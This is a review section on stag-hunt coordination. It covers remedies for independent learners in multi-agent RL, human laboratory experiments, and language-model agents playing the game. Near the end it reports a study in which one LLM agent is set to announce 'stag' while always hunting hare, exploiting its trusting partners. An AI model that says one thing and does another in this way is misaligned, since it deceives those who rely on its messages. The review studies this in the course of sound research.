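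In longer games, the critic also tends to overestimate, because it assumes ideal partners at every step and the errors build up. In foraging, using one real reward before each optimistic estimate gave clearly worse results than using two, five or ten. But using more real rewards brings the partner's actual behaviour back into the estimate, so the designer has to find a middle value.

Assuming that the other player will go along does the most harm when the players prefer different equilibria. In a game used by Mohammadi and colleagues, one equilibrium gives the first player 7 and the second 5, and the other gives them 4 and 6. If both players make this assumption, the first picks the action that could bring 7 and the second picks the one that could bring 6. These actions don't match, so both get 1. Even in a stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium, an agent trained this way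 would keep hunting stag with a partner that never does.

### Anticipating the partner's learning

An agent can instead take into account that its own behaviour changes what the partner learns. Shcherbinin and colleagues' opponent-aware term, which enlarged the stag basin in their 2026 study, is one example. In the simplest version of this approach, the agent works out how its own probability of hunting stag affects the partner's next gradient step, and counts what it would gain from that change.

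In the running example, the extra gain turns agent 1's gradient into

(h − c + m − g) × [θ2 − p* + η(h − g)θ1],

where η is the size of the partner's step. The new term is always positive, because hunting stag more often teaches the partner to do the same. If both agents start at 1/2 and both look ahead, an η above 1/8 makes them move towards stag at any g.

With realistic step sizes, the effect is much smaller. At g = −1 and η = 0.01, the probability of playing stag above which two identical agents move towards it falls only from 0.667 to 0.647. To get a large effect, the designer has to assume that the partner learns much faster per step than it actually does. The agent also needs to know the partner's payoffs and learning rule, and if the partner has stopped learning, the extra term rewards the agent for influence it doesn't have.

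### Risk-seeking learners

The earlier analysis of evolving populations showed that risk-seeking agents have a lower belief threshold because they give high rewards extra weight. Researchers had already applied the idea to reinforcement learning by 2022, when Noorani and Baras studied independent policy gradient learners with different risk attitudes (listed in the review *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

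Newer work connects this to optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the fact that a risk-seeking value is the answer to an optimisation problem:

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)] = the maximum, over imagined partner behaviour, of (expected reward) − (1/β) × (distance from actual behaviour).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At g = −4 and β = 1, an agent whose partner picks at random evaluates stag as though the partner chose it 99.75% of the time. The imagined average reward is 1.99 and the penalty is 0.68, so stag is valued at about 1.31, compared with 1 for hare. As β grows, the penalty shrinks to zero and the agent assumes, as in Pareto Actor-Critic, that the partner will do whatever is best. Smaller values of β give a milder optimism that still depends on how the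 partner behaves.

The paper uses this to derive an actor-critic algorithm that each agent can run separately. On cooperative benchmarks, the algorithm coordinated better than risk-neutral learners and older optimistic methods. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) applies the same exponential objective to teams that improve one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Such teams can get stuck at a poor joint policy, just as a pair can get stuck at hare, and the greater weight on high rewards can get them out.

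*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) trained agents for 3,000 episodes on a repeated stag hunt. Its risk-seeking version of PPO learned to cooperate steadily, its risk-averse version settled on hare, and ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63% of the time. But the opponent in this test drew a new random strategy at every step instead of learning, so it hunted stag about half of the time on average. Against such an opponent, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if p* is below 1/2, so the risk-seeking agent's cooperation isn't evidence that two learners would learn to hunt stag together.

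A further test in the same paper added noise to the partner's behaviour. At a noise level of 40%, cooperation fell to about 0.5 among risk-averse agents and stayed above 0.9 among risk-seeking ones. It also stayed above 0.9 among risk-neutral agents, so avoiding risk aversion was enough in that case. (The paper uses β = 1 for risk-seeking agents in the first test and for risk-averse agents in the second, so its settings are hard to compare.)

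### Training on other rewards

Tang and colleagues leave the learner alone and change the game it trains on. Their method, reward randomisation, has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions at random.
2. Train a separate pair of agents on each with ordinary policy gradient.
3. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best one.
4. Continue training that pair in the original game if necessary.

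Training the agents under other payoffs first works because many of those payoffs make stag easy to learn. Once both agents hunt stag, they are deep inside the stag basin of the original game, so they continue to hunt stag when the original payoffs return.

Their Theorem 2 covers the two-player stag hunt. If all four payoffs are uniformly random between −1 and 1, and so are the starting probabilities between 0 and 1, at least one pair finds stag with a probability of at least

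1 − 0.6^N.

The exact figure is slightly lower. In a quarter of the random games, stag is the better action whatever the partner does, and all pairs learn to play it. In another quarter, matching the partner is best, and by symmetry half of the pairs end at stag. All other pairs end at hare or at a mismatch. The chance of success is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 per draw, and the chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − 0.625^N. The proof seems to count some games in which mismatching is best as successes.

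The correction hardly matters in practice, since ten draws succeed 99.1% of the time rather than 99.4%, whatever the original payoffs. Ten ordinary restarts at g = −4, each with a 5.6% chance of success, succeed only 44% of the time. In the ten-round stag hunt described earlier, where p* is 51/52, agents learned to hunt under payoffs of 4 for a joint stag and 0 for anything else.

In longer games, Tang and colleagues randomise the reward weights on a few events. In Monster-Hunt, a version of Markov Stag Hunt, catching the monster together gives each agent 5, meeting it alone gives −2 and an apple gives 2. If the game is treated as a single choice, p* is 4/7. Reward randomisation beat six alternatives, including shared rewards, several independent runs and three methods that encourage exploration. Some pairs learned to wait together in a corner for the monster. The best strategy, which the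 full method always reached, was to meet first and then walk towards the monster side by side. In Escalation, removing the penalty for being left alone was enough to find the best strategy.

The largest test was a two-player version of *Agar.io*, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two agents catch prey faster if they surround it together, but the larger agent can then eat its partner. An agent loses reward when it loses mass in the standard setting, but not in the aggressive setting. The table shows the average reward over three runs.

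| Training | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Several runs, keeping the best | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar situations | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Shared rewards | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Selfish, no reward for eating the partner | not tried | 6.0 |
| Reward randomisation with further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that sharing rewards isn't enough in complex games. That holds in the aggressive setting because of its particular rules. When one agent eats the other, the eater gains and the victim loses nothing, so the pair's total reward goes up. With shared rewards, the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it. Removing the reward for eating the partner worked better. In the standard setting, however, shared rewards were the best of the four reward functions tried, and the final policy came from further training the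 agents that had used them. Reward randomisation can therefore use shared rewards where they help.

The *Agar.io* comparison used the same total amount of training for the main alternatives, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation. However, the designer needs to know which events the rewards depend on and to control both agents, because a partner trained by someone else may not have learned to hunt stag.

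To prepare for such partners, Tang and colleagues trained an agent against a mixture of the strategies that the method had found. In the ten-round stag hunt, the agent hunted stag in 9.3 rounds with a partner that always hunted stag, but in 3.6 rounds on average with one that always hunted hare. Tang and colleagues present this as successful adaptation. With the original payoffs, where hunting stag alone gives −50, the agent would score about −174 over ten rounds with the hare-hunting partner, while always choosing hare would give it 10. The number of stag hunts also varied greatly between runs.

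### Watching future partners

If a group already hunts stag, a newcomer can learn from watching it. Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, observationally augmented self-play, gives the learner a small set of recorded situations and the actions that members of the group took in them. The agent trains in simulation with copies of the other players, and each update adds two gradients:

update = policy gradient + κ × gradient of the log-probability of the recorded actions.

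The first part favours high rewards, and the second pulls all the simulated players towards what the group does. κ sets the balance between the two and was 1 in the experiments. There are too few records to copy a whole policy from, but the learner can use them to work out which equilibrium to aim for.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a version of this for a simpler process, in which players take turns switching to their best reply. The theorem applies if moving one player's policy closer to an equilibrium always moves the other player's best reply closer too. Under that condition, correcting the starting policy to match the records never shrinks the basin of the group's equilibrium, and it enlarges the basin for at least one possible record.

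Their stag hunt was Markov Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid, with the same rewards for plants and joint catches but no penalty for stepping on the stag alone. Treated as a single choice, the game has a p* of only 1/5, so the main difficulty was probably finding the stag together. Two agents that trained together without records didn't learn to hunt stag in any replicate. With a moderate number of records from stag hunters, the learner often learned to, and then earned almost as much with its new partner as two trained hunters earn together. Copying the records without using the policy gradient wasn't enough.

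In a separate traffic game, ten cars had to avoid collisions. Some training runs settled on driving on the left and others on the right. Twenty records, two per car, were enough to get a new car to drive on the correct side.

The method can't get a group to hunt stag if it doesn't already. Lerer and Peysakhovich first had to train stag hunters by giving agents no reward for plants and a small reward for hunting alone, much like reward randomisation. If the group hunts hare, a newcomer trained with the records learns to hunt hare too, which is the best reply but leaves everyone at the worse equilibrium. A constant κ can also create new equilibria during training, although the experiments showed no sign of this.

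### The case for hare

Hare has an advantage when a partner changes after training, although all these remedies are meant to prevent it. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on a stag hunt in a 9 × 9 grid. The agents collect resources and then meet for payoffs of h = 4, g = 0 and c = m = 2.

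The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare and earned a combined return of about 20. The least risk-averse ones settled on stag and earned about 60. Gonzales and colleagues call the hare outcome risk-dominant, but p* is 2/(2 + 2), or exactly 1/2, so neither equilibrium is. That makes this game especially sensitive to risk attitudes. With Mohammadi and colleagues' formula, the threshold is

p*(β) = 1/(e^(2β) + 1),

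which rises above 1/2 as soon as β is negative. At β = −1 it is already 0.88.

The researchers then made one partner unreliable. With probability δ, it took a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, instead of following its learned policy. The hare pairs kept nearly all of their earlier return at every δ tested, while the stag pairs' returns dropped sharply.

Measuring these losses relative to what each pair earned before makes hare look better than it is. A hare pair that keeps all of its 20 points still earns less than a stag pair that keeps half of its 60, and the stag pair falls behind only if it loses more than two thirds of its return. In a payoff table, where a deviating partner hunts hare, stag remains the better choice as long as δ is below 1 − p*. The partner can therefore deviate up to half of the time in this game, but only up to one time in six in the running example at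 g = −4. The case for hare is much stronger when hunting stag alone is heavily penalized.

At each step, the algorithm used all agents' estimated values to solve for a joint equilibrium, so these agents were not independent learners either. The experiment shows which equilibrium risk-averse players choose and how robust it is, but not whether independent learners would find it.

A second test, in the cooking game *Overcooked*, supports risk aversion more strongly. Two agents prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The degree of risk aversion made little difference to what agents earned with the partners they had trained with. When the partner deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while less risk-averse and risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. When paired with strangers trained by a method that looks for a Nash equilibrium, moderately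 risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. This compares two members of the same team, so it doesn't show whether the team did better.

An agent can also limit its losses without giving up on stag. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021) notes that hostile partners can exploit learners that cooperate well in the stag hunt, and gives each agent a budget for the risks it takes by cooperating. Agents that started with a budget of zero cooperated little with each other over 100 rounds. Agents that started with a budget of 1 did better with every type of partner except the hostile one, against which they earned only slightly less.

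## Do people and language-model agents fail in the same way?

People who play stag hunts in a laboratory also choose hare more often as p* rises. But they know the payoffs from the start, and some groups reach stag in games where independent learners would nearly always settle on hare. Language-model agents know the payoffs too, but so far their results seem to depend more on messages, wording and the mix of models than on p*.

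### Stag hunts in the laboratory

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier experiments with 970 people, who could not communicate and changed partners between rounds. It describes each game by the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability of the partner hunting hare at which stag is still the better choice. This equals 1 − p*.

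In five of the games, c equals m, so rescaling their payoffs gives the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1) with different values of g.

| g | p* | People | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% |
| −1.2 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% |
| −2 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% |
| −3 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% |

The share of stag hunters should grow if it starts above p* and shrink if it starts below. It moved in the predicted direction in four of the five games. In the fifth, with g = −1.2, the share started just above p* but fell.

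Most earlier experiments used games with similar thresholds, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range of thresholds. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts in each of 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. In every game h was 90 and m was 60, while c ranged from 25 to 85 and g from 10 to 40. In half of the games c is below m, which the definition used here excludes, but the formula for p* still holds. The table sorts the games into four groups of four.

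| p* | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 | Lowest and highest game in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24–0.38 | 81% | 95% | 91% and 97% |
| 0.40–0.47 | 67% | 65% | 40% and 84% |
| 0.53–0.67 | 48% | 21% | 10% and 36% |
| 0.80–0.91 | 48% | 23% | 9% and 50% |

Payoff dominance predicts stag in all sixteen games, but by round 15 most students were choosing it in only seven. Risk dominance does much better because it predicts stag only when p* is below 1/2, and all seven were among the eight games that meet that condition. The size of the basin mattered mainly below 1/2, where students chose stag more often when p* was lower.

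The case for basin size over risk dominance is stronger in the older data, where basin size predicted choices in round 8 and knowing whether stag was risk-dominant did not improve the prediction. Groups playing the same game also varied widely. At p* = 0.75, some sessions ended with everyone hunting stag and others with no one hunting it.

The results of two games in the new experiment are hard to explain by p*. Half of the students hunted stag at p* = 0.80, but only 40% did at p* = 0.47. A lone stag hunter got 40 in the first game and only 20 in the second. The students may have paid more attention to how much they could lose by hunting stag alone than to how that loss compared with the loss from hunting hare while the other player hunted stag.

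Comparing the first-round share with p* predicts the direction of change in 13 of the 16 games. In the other three, the comparison predicted a move towards stag, but the students moved towards hare. Another test by Dal Bó and colleagues counts against risk aversion as the explanation. They paid 70 other students in lottery tickets, so that each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $35. This removes the usual reason for risk aversion, yet by round 15 the two groups did not differ significantly in any game.

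Context mattered more. When 68 students played only the game with p* = 0.62, the share choosing stag rose to a high level with experience. Among the students who played sixteen games at once, that share fell to 20%. Those students also chose stag more often in round 1 when the neighbouring games on the screen had low thresholds. An independent learner that trains separately on each game would not be affected by the neighbouring games.

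### Where people do better

Exact policy gradient leads to hare whenever p* is above 1/2 and both agents start near 1/2. The students who played the single game at p* = 0.62 did better than that, as did the sessions at 0.75 that ended with everyone hunting stag. People can see before the first round that joint stag pays more than joint hare, and this seems to attract them to stag.

*Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) isolates this effect by comparing two games with the same p*, 0.54. In round 1, 64% of people chose stag in the first game and 81% in the second. By round 75, the figures were 50% and 88%. In the first game, the payoff was 62 for joint stag and 61 for joint hare. The gap between the two equilibria was larger in the second game, and Silva argues that this gap drew people to stag. The losses from a mismatch were the same in both games (h − c = 11 and m − g = 13), so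 a pair of policy gradient learners would follow the same gradients in both.

People also hunt stag more when they can expect to meet the same partner more often. Dal Bó and colleagues found this among the older experiments at p* = 0.80.

In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), more than 600 people played in pairs that stayed together for several rounds. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay for an investment that permanently raised h for the pair. They then saw each other's decision and played a stag hunt. An investment lowers p*, and it also suggests that the investor intends to hunt stag, since it pays off only if both players do.

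Most pairs coordinated on stag, although many invested too little. People who scored higher on a test of reading others' mental states from photographs of eyes invested more and chose stag more often. Overall, 43% of pairs reached the best possible outcome, and a pair whose average score was one standard deviation higher was about five percentage points more likely to do so. This fits the importance of visible moves in Yoshida and colleagues' hunt, but people with higher scores may also differ in other ways.

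In weak-link games, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward, people have no such advantage. Dal Bó and colleagues report that in experiments beginning with one by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990, groups showed a strong tendency to settle quickly on the lowest effort. Peysakhovich and Lerer's learners also coordinated poorly in this game. Even a player who knows that high effort would be best for everyone has little reason to choose it without being confident that every other member of the group will too.

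### Language-model agents without messages

A language-model agent reads the rules, the payoffs and a record of earlier rounds as text, then writes its choice. It can adapt during a game because the record grows, but its weights don't change, and the next game starts with an empty record. So it is not an independent learner in the strict sense, but the same threshold applies to its choices.

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt for three rounds. Each got 10 if all four chose stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 3. So h = 10, c = m = 3 and g = 0, which makes p* 0.3. Because all three partners have to choose stag, an agent that expects them to choose independently needs to be 67% confident in each, since 0.3^(1/3) is 0.67.

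The cooperation rate was 0% when the four agents were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and 52.2% in groups of two pairs, each pair from one model family. The paper gives no number of trials for the stag hunt. The 52.2% rate and the 96.7% reported below would both fit 90 rounds, or 30 games of three rounds. The paper's other main experiment used 30 games per condition.

Untrained independent learners would fail in this game too, since three partners choosing at random all hunt stag in only one round in eight. But the language models had no training phase during which they could drift towards hare, and changing the mix of models was enough to raise the rate from 0% to 52.2%. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them coordinate.

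In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) used a harder game. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played for 20 rounds. If all ten chose stag, each got 20. Otherwise, stag hunters got 0 and hare hunters got 12. Here p* is 0.6, so an agent must be about 94% confident (0.6^(1/9)) that each of its nine partners will choose stag.

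In the baseline, agents sent no messages and saw only their own past choices and a summary of the group's last result. Their total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less, averaged 2,082 over 12 runs. Always hunting stag together would give about 2,566, and always hunting hare about 1,540. Given these totals, all ten agents must have hunted stag together in between 53% and 80% of rounds, weighted in the same way. Ilami and Heydari call this near-optimal, which is generous, but the agents did far better than independent learners starting near 1/2 would.

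The failures also looked different from a drift to the safe equilibrium. In one condition, agents could observe a few of the others, mostly late in the game, and the average total was 1,247, less than the group would have earned by always hunting hare. Many agents must therefore have kept hunting stag when the rest of the group did not all join them.

### One-word messages

Madmoun and Lahlou also let each agent send one non-binding word to the whole group before choosing. The cooperation rate rose from 0% to 96.7% in the groups of four different models, and from 52.2% to 100% in the groups of two pairs. The agents soon settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds.

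The payoffs help make such a message believable. Because c equals m, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. If c were larger than m, a hare hunter would have a reason to lie.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used the same four models, payoffs and one-word messages in 20 games of five rounds. When no agent was deceptive, all four chose stag in 77% of rounds. Stag fell from 98% of individual choices in the first round to 85% in the fifth.

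Given the averages, p* wouldn't predict this decline. If each partner independently hunts stag 85% of the time, all three do so in 61% of rounds, twice the share needed. But the failures were concentrated in some games, where hare may well have become the better choice. About half of the choices in failed rounds were still stag, so some agents kept hunting stag without success while others had switched to hare.

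A small change to the instructions greatly changed how the agents played. When El Mir and colleagues removed the number of players, all four agents hunted stag in every round. The payoffs were the same as before, and the agents still saw everyone's messages.

Messages also make agents easier to exploit. El Mir and colleagues programmed one agent to say "stag" and always hunt hare. The other three still chose stag half the time and received an average payoff of 1.5 per round, when hare would have given them 3. In a public goods game, where agents contribute to a shared pot and can punish one another, Madmoun and Lahlou found that messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. They attribute the loss to other agents exploiting and punishing those that had signalled cooperation. When contributions earned a higher return, messages raised payoffs.

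### Do the failures track p*?

The table compares the conditions without deceptive agents.

| Agents | p* | Confidence needed in each partner | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models (Madmoun and Lahlou) | 0.3 | 67% | No | 0% |
| Two pairs of related models (Madmoun and Lahlou) | 0.3 | 67% | No | 52.2% |
| Four different models (Madmoun and Lahlou) | 0.3 | 67% | Yes | 96.7% |
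| Two pairs of related models (Madmoun and Lahlou) | 0.3 | 67% | Yes | 100% |
| Four different models (El Mir and colleagues) | 0.3 | 67% | Yes | 77% |
| Ten copies of one model (Ilami and Heydari) | 0.6 | 94% | No | 53–80% |

At the same p*, results ranged from 0% to 100%, and the ten agents with the higher threshold did better than the four different models without messages. The threshold therefore can't explain these differences. It may still matter, because none of these studies isolated its effect by varying the payoffs of the stag hunt while keeping the models and instructions the same. Dal Bó and colleagues ran that kind of test with people. Ilami and Heydari also chose their game after trial runs, because their model coordinated too easily when fewer than ten stag hunters were enough.

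Newer models did well in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), but the test was easy. With no corrupted agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 all earned the maximum of 4 per round, while GPT-5-mini earned 3.64 and Llama-3.1-8B earned 3.56. In games where both players had to hunt stag, h = 4, c = m = 2 and g = 0, so p* is 1/2. These results come only from pairs, and in some games one stag hunter was enough. The second player also saw the first player's choice, and the instructions told agents to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

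### Have the models read about the game?

Language models have probably seen many discussions of the stag hunt in their training text, and all four studies used the words "stag" and "hare". Madmoun and Lahlou described joint stag hunting in their instructions as "the best collective outcome", and Ilami and Heydari told their agents that everyone earns far more by coordinating on stag. Dal Bó and colleagues instead labelled the actions "1" and "2" for their students.

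Familiarity could explain why El Mir and colleagues' agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, before they had any experience with one another. It could also explain how quickly agents agreed on a word. But familiarity isn't sufficient for cooperation, because the same four models had a 0% cooperation rate in the same game without messages. Texts about the stag hunt also explain why hare is safe, so an agent familiar with them could choose either option.

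GPT-4o's play is an example of the second. In 12 of the 27 games with a deceptive agent, GPT-4o chose hare in the first round, before anyone could have known about the deception. In one of these games, every agent had sent the word "stag", but GPT-4o's written reasoning treated differences in capitalisation as a possible sign of uncertainty.

Researchers could test whether familiarity matters by giving the actions neutral names and varying g, while keeping the rest of the instructions the same. If agents still hunted stag at a low p* and stopped at a high one, it would be less likely that they were just recognizing a famous game. The models in these studies predate the strongest ones available in December 2026, so their success rates may not apply to those newer models.
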